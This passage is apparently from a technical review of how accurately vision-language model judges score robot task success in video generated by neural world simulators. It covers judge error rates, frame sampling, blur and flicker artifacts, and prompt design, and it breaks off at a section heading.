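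For the policy with noise 0.1, if GPT-4o read every video correctly, half of the videos showed a success and the simulator is to blame. If only 9% showed a success, GPT-4o must have accepted at least 45% of the failures. In the validation, GPT-4o accepted none of the failures in LIBERO's own rendered video, but this rules out such errors only if GPT-4o is as accurate on generated video as on rendered video. The validation was supposed to support that conclusion, so using it to blame the simulator is circular.

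A policy that succeeds 67% of the time received about the same score as one that succeeds 9% of the time, so either the simulator distorted the outcomes or GPT-4o's error rates changed with the policy. If the simulator had reproduced the right success rates and GPT-4o had made mistakes at the same rates for every policy, the better policy would have scored clearly higher, as long as GPT-4o accepted successes more often than failures.

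GPT-4o's error rate could vary with action noise. Noisy actions produce erratic movement, and probably stranger frames, because the simulator was trained on few such actions. If GPT-4o tends to judge ambiguous evidence as success, as *FailBench* found for another model, it would be most lenient on the noisiest-looking videos.

It is just as hard to tell whether the simulator or the judge causes the underestimates. They are largest on LIBERO-Long, which has the longest tasks. Longer rollouts give the simulator more time to drift, which can turn a success into a failure. They also leave more action between the frames the judge sees, which can make the judge miss a success.

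### The later version of the paper

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the study with a new title and more authors. The abstract now stresses that success rates in the neural simulator correlate highly with real ones, and that the order of policies holds across versions, sizes and stages of training. It no longer mentions underestimating familiar policies or overestimating unfamiliar ones, but it still says that realistic object interaction is difficult to generate.

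The main comparison has moved from LIBERO to physical robots. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the revised paper, gives these success rates for three policies on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task:

| Policy | Physical robot | Neural simulator |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The match is far closer than in the LIBERO experiments. With 170 real trials per policy, chance alone would produce gaps of about three or four points. The correlation for individual tasks is 0.78, so larger errors on those tasks partly cancel in the averages.

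This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole on these policies and tasks, but weaker evidence about the judge. GPT-4o still gives the verdicts, now with partial credit for near misses, and these are still compared with the real outcomes. A judge whose false positives and false negatives cancel would give the same averages. The three policies are also ordinary trained ones, so the close match does not show that the problem with noisy actions has gone away.

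### What a valid test needs

A valid test needs human labels on the generated rollouts to measure the judge's errors, and the true outcomes of the same actions to measure the simulator's errors.

This test would be fairly easy to run in LIBERO. Researchers could save the actions the policy chose during each generated rollout and run them in LIBERO from the same starting state. LIBERO's checker would supply the true outcome, people would label what the generated video shows, and GPT-4o would judge the video as usual. For the policy with noise 0.1, comparing the human labels with GPT-4o's verdicts would show directly how many of the accepted videos contained a visible failure. The same test is slower on a physical robot because someone has to restore the scene each time.

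The judge should get the same prompt, frames and cut-off in the test as in actual use. Labellers should not see its verdicts and should be able to answer "unclear". More than one person should label each video, because Chen's single labeller could not decide on many of the recorded clips.

The test also needs many failures, including some from policies unlike those in the simulator's training data. A sample the size of *VLAW*'s would be too small to measure a false-positive rate well. If 20 of 40 rollouts showed failures and the judge accepted two of those failures, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30%.

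The judge should also score LIBERO's own video of the same actions. Otherwise, low accuracy on the generated rollouts might only mean that the tasks were hard to judge. Where both videos show the same outcome, any difference in accuracy comes from how the generated one looks.

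## How often verdicts on generated video agree with people

Few researchers have measured how often a judge's success verdicts on generated video match people's. Tseng and colleagues report in the appendix to *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (November 2025) that their judge agreed with people on 66% to 79% of rollouts, depending on the task. The best detector in *FailBench* had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on video that did not come from a neural simulator. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but judges clearly make many mistakes on both kinds of video.

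### Gemini 2.5 Pro on generated robot video

Tseng and colleagues adapted Cosmos-Predict2, an open video model with two billion parameters, to generate frames from a robot's actions. They tested it on four tasks from RoboMimic, a set of manipulation tasks in a conventional simulator. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drink can to another bin, and in Square it places a square nut on a rod. In Tool Hang, it assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it.

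Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes or no to whether each rollout completed the task, based on evenly spaced frames and a list of success and failure criteria. People also judged the rollouts. The correlations below are between the policies' success rates in the generated video and in RoboMimic. The last column gives the average length of a skilled human demonstration, calculated from the size of the training data.

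| Task | Gemini agrees with people | Correlation, Gemini judging | Correlation, people judging | Demonstration length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.79 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 45 steps |
| Can | 0.71 | 0.801 | 0.860 | 115 steps |
| Square | 0.68 | 0.810 | 0.849 | 150 steps |
| Tool Hang | 0.66 | 0.790 | 0.833 | 475 steps |

A judge that always gave the same verdict would agree with people fairly often. Averaged over the eight policies for each task, success rates in RoboMimic range from 45% to 58%. If the generated videos showed similar rates, always giving the more common verdict would match people on 55% to 58% of rollouts. Gemini's agreement is more than 20 points higher than that on Lift but only 10 to 13 points higher on the other tasks.

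The appendix does not show how many people labelled rollouts, how many rollouts they labelled, or whether Gemini's errors were mostly false positives or false negatives. If they labelled 400 rollouts per task (eight policies from 50 starting positions each), the drop from 0.79 to 0.66 would be about four standard errors. If they labelled only 50 per task, it would be about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

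Replacing people with Gemini lowers the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.06, but correlation across policies can be high even when individual verdicts are poor. If a judge misreads 34% of successes and 34% of failures for every policy, a policy whose videos show success 30% of the time scores 44% on average, and one whose videos show success 70% of the time scores 56%. The policies stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 13. Correlation doesn't measure that shrinkage, and the individual errors behind it matter a lot when each verdict serves as a reward.

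The paper's main results table appears to mix human and automated scoring. The paper describes an automated pipeline with a vision-language judge, but only the table's correlation for Lift, 0.879, matches the appendix's figure for Gemini. The correlations for Can and Tool Hang are those from human scoring, and the correlation for Square, 0.847, is within 0.002 of the human figure. The appendix's Gemini figures for these three tasks are 0.04 to 0.06 lower and are the right ones to use for the automated pipeline.

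Tseng and colleagues describe two ways in which Gemini went wrong:

- **It counted frames after the task was complete.** The prompt said to ignore them, but Gemini sometimes used them anyway. The simulator keeps generating video after the robot has lifted the cube, and artifacts can appear in that part. This presumably turns some successes into failures.
- **It missed a failure between the sampled frames.** Gemini saw only some of the frames, so it could pass a rollout in which something went wrong in a skipped interval.

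Different criteria may also explain some of the disagreement. For Lift, Gemini had to fail a video if it was blurred, if the cube was not always visible, or if the two camera views were inconsistent. According to the appendix, people judged whether each rollout was successfully completed, but it does not specify whether they applied the same rules about video quality. If they did not, Gemini could disagree with them even when it followed its instructions correctly.

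### OSCAR's validation used recorded video

Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, present a neural simulator for several kinds of robot and use GPT-5 to judge its rollouts. They report that GPT-5 matched human labels on 78 of 100 clips, but those clips were recordings of physical robots, not generated video. They chose 50 successes and 50 failures from RoboArena, a project that evaluates policies on real robots in many places.

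GPT-5 rejected 45 of the 50 failures, a specificity of 0.90 (95% confidence interval about 0.79 to 0.96). It accepted 33 of the 50 successes, a recall of 0.66 (95% confidence interval about 0.52 to 0.78).

Wu and Gao then gave GPT-5 the same prompt and 32 frames from each of 455 generated rollouts, covering seven policies in 65 scenes. They compared its verdicts with the outcomes on the physical robots, not with human labels of the generated videos, so *OSCAR*, like the WorldGym study, doesn't measure how often verdicts on generated video agree with people.

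Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 under-reports success rather than inflating it. That depends on how good the policy is. If a policy succeeds a share s of the time, these error rates give it an expected score of

0.66s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.56s

The score is correct when the true success rate, s, is about 23%. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time would score about 44%, but one that succeeds 5% of the time would score about 13%. A judge that underestimates success on a balanced test can therefore still overestimate it for weak policies.

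On the generated rollouts, the estimated success rates differed from the real ones by only 1.7 percentage points on average, which is surprisingly accurate for a judge that misses a third of successes. If the simulator had reproduced every outcome and GPT-5 had made errors at the same rates as on the recordings, a gap this small would require the policies' real success rates to be within about four points of 23% on average. If they are not, GPT-5's error rates must be different on generated video, or its errors and the simulator's must partly cancel out. Human labels on the 455 rollouts would help show which explanation is right.

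### A judge tested on matched Unity and generated scenes

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *WMEVAL*, though not of task success. They built nine scenes in the game engine Unity and compared its video with video from neural simulators under matched actions. One test measures scene consistency, or how well the video matches its text description as the camera turns.

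For each description, GPT-5.4 writes a rubric with up to five items about the surroundings and up to five about the objects. An item might cover the layout, the lighting, or the colour of an object. GPT-5.4 also acts as the judge. It receives the description, a reference image and 18 frames from the first ten seconds of the video, and scores each item from 0 to 3. Three people rated 126 videos on the same items and scale without knowing which system had made each video. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

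| Source of the video | Judge | People | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.917 | 0.904 | +0.013 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | +0.047 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | +0.110 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | +0.256 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | +0.227 |

The judge and the people give Unity's video nearly the same scores, but the judge scores video from all four neural simulators higher than people do. Because the scenes, rubrics, judge and raters are the same, this gap cannot come from a general tendency of the judge to score higher than people on this rubric. Tseng and colleagues' appendix lacks this control because it does not report how often Gemini agreed with people on RoboMimic's own video.

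However, the averages for the Unity control come from only six videos, one for each combination of scene and viewpoint, compared with 30 for each neural simulator. Nearly all the Unity videos are also good, so a judge that gave everything high marks would look accurate on them. Unity videos with deliberate faults, such as missing objects or wrong colours, would be a stronger control.

The gap is small for LingBot-World, which people rated highly, and large for the two systems that people rated near 0.5. This suggests that GPT-5.4 overlooks faults that people penalize, rather than misreading every generated frame. The equivalent mistake in a success detector would be a false positive. But a judge that overlooks a change in the background may still correctly detect whether an apple is on a plate, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate the error in success verdicts.

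GPT-5.4 still ranks the five sources almost as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The two rankings differ only in the order of LingBot-World and Project Genie, which the judge scores nearly identically. But people's scores for the neural simulators span 0.34 and the judge's only 0.16, so the judge separates good simulators from bad ones less than people do. Hu and colleagues therefore use its scores only to compare systems with each other.

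*GigaWorld-1* (2026) has a much larger sample, with human scores for more than 5,000 robot rollout videos. Its judge is the open model Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned for this scoring. It matches the human score exactly for 87.8% of videos and is within one level for 99.2%. Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large errors more, is lower, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the scores also reflect the video's fidelity, none of these figures measures how often the judge is right about success alone.

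### Judges on Genie and Veo frames

Two prominent Google DeepMind studies of agents in the company's own neural simulators do not appear to report how often an automatic judge agrees with people on generated frames.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays video games from the images on the screen. It also acts and learns in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural simulator that responds to keyboard and mouse controls. During self-improvement, one Gemini model sets tasks and another scores each attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

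The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring prompt until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The team describes collecting human judgments for calibration only on attempts in games, where an engine renders the frames. Its description of the reward model gives no agreement rate for either games or Genie 3. The paper shows SIMA 2 reaching places in Genie 3 worlds, but presents this as a qualitative evaluation of the agent, not a test of the judge.

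The scoring rubric also includes whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions, so an agent that reached the campfire by a wandering route could lose points even though it completed the task. Even with human labels, a fair test would need to separate these deductions from errors about whether the agent completed the task.

The closest published comparison is the Project Genie row in *WMEVAL*, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.890 and people scored 0.780. The row covers 30 videos from Google's Genie line of simulators, but the judge is different from the one in *SIMA 2*, and the questions are about scenes rather than success.

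In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, people scored the generated rollouts, so the study provides evidence about the simulator but not about an automatic judge. The Gemini Robotics Team leaves automatic scoring by vision-language models to future work. The team's safety tests do use a Gemini model, but it filters the starting images and requests before any rollout begins.

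The success rates that people assigned to the Veo rollouts were lower than those on the physical robots, though the policies ranked in much the same order. Because people did the scoring, an overly strict vision-language judge cannot have caused the shortfall. When an automated pipeline underestimates success, as WorldGym's first version did for OpenVLA, the simulator could also be responsible.

### Some judges are too lenient and others too strict

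*RoboGaze* (2026) found judges that were too strict, unlike the lenient ones in *WMEVAL*. Its benchmark contains 914 clips from five video generators, and people annotated each clip for defects such as broken physics or errors in task logic. Standard vision-language judges were right about only 17% of clean clips on average, because they reported defects that people had not found. *RoboGaze* splits the work among several specialized prompts and has a critic check their findings, which raised accuracy on clean clips to 85%.

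The table compares the direction of error in these studies with two earlier tests on recorded video.

| Study | Judge | Video | What the judge assesses | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | GPT-4o | recorded | task success | strict: rejects 19% of successes, accepts 3% of failures |
| Wu and Gao | GPT-5 | recorded | full completion | strict: rejects 34% of successes, accepts 10% of failures |
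| Scardecchia and Yang | Claude Opus 5.5 | recorded | task success | lenient: rejects no successes, accepts 25% of failures |
| Tseng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | generated | completion and video quality | not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | generated | match with a description | lenient: scores 0.05 to 0.26 above people |
| *RoboGaze* | standard vision-language judges | generated | defects | strict: wrong about 83% of clean clips |

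Judges can be too lenient or too strict on both recorded and generated video, so neither error indicates a problem specific to generated frames. *VLAW* and *RoboWorld* also report judges that were too lenient.

The question the judge is asked may matter more. A model asked to list a video's faults may report some even when the video is good, while a model asked to check a video against a description may accept it when unsure. This would fit the results of *RoboGaze* and *WMEVAL*, but the two studies also use different models, simulators and scoring methods. A team cannot assume that its judge will err on the safe side just because another team's did.

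### Which explanations the comparisons can test

Differences between studies are hard to interpret because several things change at once. Tseng and colleagues, for example, use different judges, prompts, robots and kinds of video from Wu and Gao. Comparisons within a study are more useful, particularly if only one thing changes.

*WMEVAL* comes closest to isolating the effect of video type, because the same judge and people score Unity and generated versions of the same scenes. The main remaining confound is that the generated versions are also worse. The RoboCasa test in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* also keeps the judge fixed, but it has no human labels, so the judge's errors can't be separated from the simulator's.

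**Prompt and procedure.** *RoboGaze* tests the standard judges and its own method on the same human-annotated benchmark, so the improvement from 17% to 85% on clean clips comes from the judging method. Most of the false alarms were avoidable without changing the video. The comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because *RoboGaze* divides the work among several prompts and adds a critic.

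Tseng and colleagues found that Gemini was more accurate on shorter rollouts, but length does not explain the pattern well. Demonstrations of Tool Hang are about three times as long as those of Square, yet agreement is only two points lower. Agreement falls by eight points between Lift and Can, although their difference in length is far smaller. Longer tasks also need finer contact, have more steps, and give the simulator more time to drift. The four-task comparison cannot separate these causes.

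The videos may not have differed much in length. The policy rollouts in the simulator's training data average 400 steps for Lift, Can and Square, and 700 for Tool Hang. If the evaluation used the same limits, the videos for the first three tasks were equally long, and length would not explain the 11-point drop from Lift to Square. Lift would also have the most video left after the task was completed, and Gemini made one of its two characteristic mistakes in that part of the video.

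Hu and colleagues ran a clean test of how frame sampling affects accuracy, but on engine-rendered video. In one of their Unity scenes, a rolling ball sets off a chain of events that usually ends with a row of dominoes falling. GPT-5.4 answered multiple-choice questions about each stage. It got the whole chain right in 53% of the Unity runs with four frames per question, and in 87% with eight. Some stages last only 0.12 seconds, so a few missing frames can hide the whole event.

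This affects how to read the same test on generated video. GPT-5.4 got the whole chain right in 13 of 15 Unity runs but only 3 of 15 Project Genie runs. The Unity frames came from the stage in question, while the Project Genie frames came from the whole clip because the events did not happen at the same times. If the judge still received eight frames, they were further apart and could have missed more. Hu and colleagues argue that using the whole clip favours the neural simulator, since an event counts whenever it occurs. Both effects are possible, and only a test with more frames from the generated clips would show which is larger.

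**Labelling standard.** Some of the judges' apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as success. Wu and Gao's prompt tells the judge to report success only if the task is fully completed. In one of their examples of generated rollouts, GPT-5 labels an attempt to put food on a plate a failure, although the human evaluator of the real attempt gave credit for partial progress. The same difference could explain some of the 17 successes that GPT-5 missed among the recorded clips. If ten of those were only partial successes, relabelling them as failures would raise GPT-5's recall from 0.66 to about 0.83 with the same verdicts.

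People also disagree with each other, so even a very good judge would not always match one person's labels. Because of this disagreement, the SIMA Team collected five independent ratings per video for games without a programmed test of success.

Clearer criteria would make disagreements easier to diagnose. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues have annotators score each object separately on whether the robot chose it correctly, lifted it and placed it. Annotators also record the first criterion each failed rollout violated. If a judge answered the same three questions, researchers could trace its errors to a particular step, such as reporting a grasp that did not happen.

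Another approach is to compare judges with each other. In *Reconstruction or Semantics* (2026), three open vision-language models rate the same rollouts. The paper uses the consensus of two that agree moderately well by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It also checks its main trend with measures that do not rely on these models. Comparing models can expose an erratic judge, but two models may miss the same vanished object, so their agreement cannot replace human labels.

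## Blur, flicker and defects between sampled frames

Blur is a loss of sharp detail that spreads an object's edges over several pixels. Over-smoothing removes surface texture but can leave outlines sharp, which gives generated video a painted or oily look. Flicker is a change in brightness, colour or detail between frames that nothing in the scene explains. A task can have the same outcome with or without these defects, but they affect the judge's verdict when they hide evidence of that outcome or when the judge counts them as evidence of failure.

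### How generation causes blur and flicker

Fast movement or poor focus can blur recorded video, but a neural simulator adds other causes. Quevedo and colleagues' simulator compresses each frame into a code, which can lose fine detail, and generates new codes in ten denoising steps. At each step the network predicts roughly an average of the pictures that are still plausible, which is blurrier than any one of them. More steps narrow the range of plausible pictures, so a simulator that takes few steps to save time can leave texture unfinished.

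Flicker occurs because the simulator starts new frames from random noise. The earlier frames determine the large features of the scene, but details they don't determine, such as the grain of a table, may differ each time. Quevedo and colleagues got more accurate video of the robot's arm by generating nine frames at once than by generating one at a time, which they attribute to better consistency between frames. Generating 19 at once produced worse video than generating nine.

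Blur removes small details first. A gap of two or three pixels may be all that shows a gripper isn't touching a cup, and a blur of that width hides it. The judges in *FailBench* were already near chance when the outcome depended on contact, so blur probably does more harm on assembly tasks than on putting an apple on a plate.

### The chance of sampling a brief defect

Most judges receive only some of the frames. Suppose a defect lasts d consecutive frames and the judge gets every s-th frame. If the defect is equally likely to start at any point, the chance that at least one sampled frame contains it is about

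P = min(1, d/s)

In a video with 30 frames a second, a 0.2-second glitch lasts six frames. A judge that gets one frame a second receives every 30th frame, so it has a 6/30, or 20%, chance of receiving a frame with the glitch. If the judge gets five evenly spaced frames a second, the glitch always appears in one of them, and at 15 a second it appears in three.

Published pipelines differ in how many frames they give the judge. Sharma and colleagues use every third frame of a rollout of up to 40 steps, while Scardecchia and Yang use frames 0, 20 and 40. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), which adapts the prompt from the WorldGym study, uses five frames spread evenly over each video. *FailBench* uses 32 frames, as do Wu and Gao. The table applies each scheme to a 40-frame rollout.

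| Frames given to the judge | Approximate spacing | Chance of sampling a one-frame defect | Chance of sampling a four-frame defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames 0, 20 and 40 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| Five, evenly spaced | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Every third | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 32, evenly spaced | 1.25 | 80% | 100% |

A fixed number of sampled frames covers long rollouts poorly. In a 400-frame rollout, 32 sampled frames are 12.5 frames apart, and the chance of catching a four-frame defect falls to 32%.

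Asking the judge several times does not reliably catch defects between sampled frames. When Sharma and colleagues evaluate a trained policy, they collect five verdicts per rollout and take the majority. This evens out randomness in the judge's answers, but if all five calls use the same frames, the judge misses the same glitch each time. If the judge receives every third frame, shifting the sample by one frame per call would cover every frame in three calls. The majority vote could still discard the one verdict based on the defective frame, so an evaluator would do better to review any rollout on which the verdicts differ.

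More frames are not always better. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, policies trained on the judge's verdicts did worse when the judge received the full video or only the last frame than when it received five frames. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model. The test used MetaWorld, a conventional simulator, so the frames had no generation artifacts for a denser sample to catch. The comparison also measured the resulting policies, not the accuracy of the verdicts. Still, it suggests that extra frames can hurt when the judge is a small model.

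On generated video, sampling density probably affects both kinds of error. A judge given few frames can miss the moment that should disqualify a rollout, as Gemini did in some of Tseng and colleagues' examples. Sampling more frames makes the judge more likely to receive one with flicker that is irrelevant to the task, which may lead it to fail a good rollout.

### Whether models notice the defects they receive

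Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Bench*, tested 19 vision-language models on artifacts in generated video. They sort artifacts into three broad domains, then into families of failure, then into 30 specific types. The domains are surface artifacts, such as faulty colour or texture; structural defects in the shape and arrangement of objects; and temporal-semantic violations, which involve several frames or common sense. Blur and over-smoothing are mostly surface artifacts, while detecting flicker requires comparing frames.

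The benchmark has 1,350 videos and 1,100 questions, divided among three tasks. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B-Instruct | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a video is real or generated | 74.0 | 53.5 | 93.6 |
| Pick the more realistic of two generated videos | 48.6 | 50.8 | 86.4 |
| Select every artifact present from six options | 9.8 | 7.3 | 80.3 |

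Guessing scores about 50% on the first two tasks, so neither model can tell which of two generated videos has the worse defects. The third task is stricter because a model must select every correct option and apparently gets no credit for finding two of three artifacts. Human experts, however, scored 80% under the same rule.

Tang and colleagues break down the results by task and difficulty but not by domain, so the results do not show whether models detect blur more reliably than impossible motion. Experts' scores for telling real videos from generated ones fall from 95.6% on the easiest videos to 90.1% on the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 68.4% to 77.2%. Seven of the open models score exactly 35.6% on the hardest videos in this task, which suggests that they gave the same answer nearly every time.

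Tang and colleagues partly blame sparse frame sampling for the defects their models missed. But the models received five frames a second, so any defect that lasted at least 0.2 seconds appeared in at least one frame. Sampling can explain why they missed shorter defects, or ones that take several close frames to recognize, such as two footballs that merge and then separate. Another of their examples is a paddle that passes through the hull of a boat. If that error stays on screen for a while, sampling doesn't explain why a model would miss it. They suggest that such a small region gets lost when the model compresses the image.

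Still images require no frame sampling. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate images from 14 generators on four criteria, using a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the judge's rank correlation with people to the correlation among people.

| Criterion | Judge with people | People with each other | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
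| Relevance to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Coherence of content | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Absence of artifacts | 0.59 | 0.64 | +0.06 |

Artifacts are the only criterion on which the judge agrees with people less than people agree with each other, and the only one it scores more leniently than they do. The bias is small, about a quarter of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and some of the artifacts, such as garbled text, rarely matter to a robot. But the pattern is consistent with a judge that gets the gist of a picture and overlooks its flaws, and missing frames can't explain it in this case.

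In *GenVideoLens*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the results by type of defect. They collected 400 convincing generated videos and 100 real ones, and had seven people label the generated videos on 15 aspects of authenticity. Eleven models then judged each aspect from eight frames per video. The scores below are F1 scores for detecting a defect. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of defects found with the share of reported defects that are real.

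| Aspect | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Edges and contours | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Consistency between frames | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Continuity of faces and movement | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

F1 depends on how common a defect is, so comparing models within a row is safer than comparing rows. The open models perform poorly on consistency between frames, as Zou and colleagues say of performance overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both do better on it than on any of the other 14 aspects. A team that runs a small open model to save money may therefore lose most of its ability to detect flicker.

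Sampling only eight frames per clip can also miss brief defects. The clips last one to five seconds, so in the longest ones the frames are more than half a second apart, and a 0.2-second defect has only about a 30% chance of appearing in one of them. Some apparent failures of perception may therefore be due to sparse sampling.

None of these studies tested whether judges can tell if a robot completed a task. A judge can fail to identify an over-smoothed surface and still correctly recognize that the cup is on the shelf. But instructing a judge to reject blurred video or disregard artifacts relies on an ability that many of these models lack.

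### Information carried only by time

The earlier study *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can identify from movement alone. It used 451 videos in which each frame, viewed on its own, looks like random noise. In most of them, the noise inside a hidden word or shape moves one way and the noise around it moves the other way. People identify the content 98% of the time. Every model tested scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two open models still scored 0% after training on 400 such videos.

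People also fail when frames are sampled more slowly. Their accuracy was 96% at 30 frames a second, 59% at ten, 13% at five and zero at one. A person who labels rollouts from a few stills has the same handicap as a judge, so human labels should come from the full video. The four models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested at different rates scored zero at all of them.

Models did much better once a conventional algorithm had computed the movement and drawn its boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o rose to 59% and Qwen2-VL-7B to 52%. This suggests a remedy for judges, but when Zou and colleagues gave two open models maps of the movement between neighbouring frames, both stayed at chance in detecting physically impossible events. Drawing the boundaries of a moving shape turns the task into reading a picture, whereas recognizing an impossible collision still requires some understanding of what should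 have happened.

Robot video is far easier to judge than moving noise, because one clear frame usually shows where the apple is. But timing matters when success depends on what caused the result. A judge that ignores frame order would have trouble telling the stove that turns red too early in Quevedo and colleagues' video from one the robot actually switched on.

Zou and colleagues tested whether frame order matters by giving Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B the frames in the right order, in random order, or with repeats. On three aspects that involve time, no F1 score changed by more than 0.03. The scores were already low, between 0.04 and 0.38, which left little room for shuffling to reduce them. The small change is less surprising for consistency between frames, because a table whose grain keeps changing is inconsistent in any order. The result is more informative for continuity of movement,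 because shuffling makes movement jump about and a model that followed the sequence should have reported many more defects.

Supplying all the frames instead of eight did not reliably help either. Scores for consistency between frames fell from 0.27 to 0.07 for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for InternVL3.5-8B. Zou and colleagues did not run these tests on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose higher consistency scores leave more room for an effect. All of this work predates the models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better.

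### What prompts say about defects

Evaluators have given judges nearly opposite instructions about poor video. Tseng and colleagues treat it as a reason to fail a rollout. Their prompt for lifting a cube lists seven grounds for failure, only one of which is that the robot did not complete the task. Another is that distortion or blurring makes the task difficult to see, which is reasonable. But under a third, any unclear video fails, such as one without sharp edges, even if the lift is easy to see.

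This convention can make a judge fail videos that show success, and it lowers a policy's score because of the simulator's defects. Suppose two policies both succeed in half of their generated videos, and blur affects 10% of one policy's videos and 30% of the other's, regardless of outcome. A judge that followed the rule exactly would score them at 45% and 35%. The ten-point gap would come only from the simulator, which may render one policy's movements less well because they are further from its training data.

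The prompt also tells Gemini to ignore everything after the task is complete, but to fail the video if the cube is not always visible. Gemini cannot follow both rules if the cube fades away after a successful lift.

Sharma and colleagues instead tell their judge, GPT-4o, in the prompt that a video prediction model made the video and that it may therefore contain artifacts. The prompt gives no instructions for handling artifacts, so GPT-4o has to decide which oddities to excuse. The likely error is a false positive. If a cup hangs slightly below the gripper, the gap may be a rendering fault or it may show that the robot never grasped the cup, and the warning makes the first reading easier to accept. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can hallucinate and that this can harm training, but they do not measure how often it hallucinates.

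The WorldGym prompt goes further by letting GPT-4o disregard object identity in low-resolution video. This avoids failing a policy because a carrot has blurred into an orange smudge, but it also accepts policies that ignore the instruction. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a policy that should put a blue cup on a plate picks up the wrong cup. If it then put that cup on the plate, a judge following the WorldGym prompt could pass it. The leniency most helps policies that follow language poorly, so it can change a ranking as well as raise the scores.

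None of the three papers appears to compare its instruction with an alternative on the same generated rollouts, so the size of these errors is unknown. It would probably be better to ask separately whether the outcome is visible and what it is. Blur would then count only when it hides the outcome, and the evaluator could report those rollouts as undecidable.

The two questions may need separate calls. When Zou and colleagues asked about five or more aspects in one prompt, their two open models gave the same answer for every aspect in over 90% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro may handle a list of seven criteria better, but Tseng and colleagues' agreement figures do not show whether it applied each criterion separately.

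### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure the effect of these defects is to add known amounts of blur or flicker to rollouts with known outcomes and count how many verdicts change. No published study appears to have done this for success detectors.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closest to testing these defects. It mixes random noise into robot images before a model scores the robot's progress. On a scale where 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 leaves only noise, the average score of one such model, VLAC, fell from 0.71 at 0 to 0.69 at 0.05 and 0.66 at 0.10. The decline is mild, but noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so a model that handles noise well could still be sensitive to blur. The test also corrupts every frame, whereas flicker is intermittent, and it measures progress scores rather than judgments of success. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) tested a robot reward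 model under changed brightness and image noise, but it measured the success of policies trained with that model, which shows the effect on individual verdicts only indirectly.

The experiment would be easy to run with a conventional simulator, whose built-in checker supplies the outcomes. Researchers could have the judge score each original rollout, then copies with various widths of blur and lengths of flicker. The outcome is the same in every copy, so any change in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual variation between calls must come from the added defect. They should count newly rejected successes and newly accepted failures separately.

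Researchers can build a control into a flicker test by placing half of the glitches on sampled frames and half between them. The judge never sees the second half, so any apparent effect of those glitches on its verdict is chance. For more realistic blur, researchers could pass the frames through a neural simulator's own encoder and decoder, which would reproduce the loss of detail from compression without generating new events. People would still need to label the most heavily altered copies, because enough alteration hides the outcome and makes "unclear" the right answer.

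## Objects that change or vanish and geometry that does not fit

A neural simulator can also generate sharp frames of impossible scenes. Without an explicit scene state, nothing ensures that a cup remains the same cup, stays in the scene, or avoids overlapping another object.

Morphing is a change in an object's shape or identity that nothing in the scene explains, such as a carrot turning into an orange block while the gripper carries it. Loss of object permanence means objects vanish, duplicate or appear from nowhere, as when a can disappears from the gripper halfway to the bin. Interpenetration means two solid objects occupy the same space. In one *RoboGaze* clip, a hand passes through a cup for 0.7 seconds.

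View disagreement means two cameras show incompatible scenes at the same moment, as when only one camera showed the can in the gripper. *ViewDreamer* (2026), a simulator that generates several camera views at once, still has trouble with wrist cameras because they move quickly. This fits Jeon and colleagues' decision to leave the wrist view out of their success scores.

### Judges that miss defects

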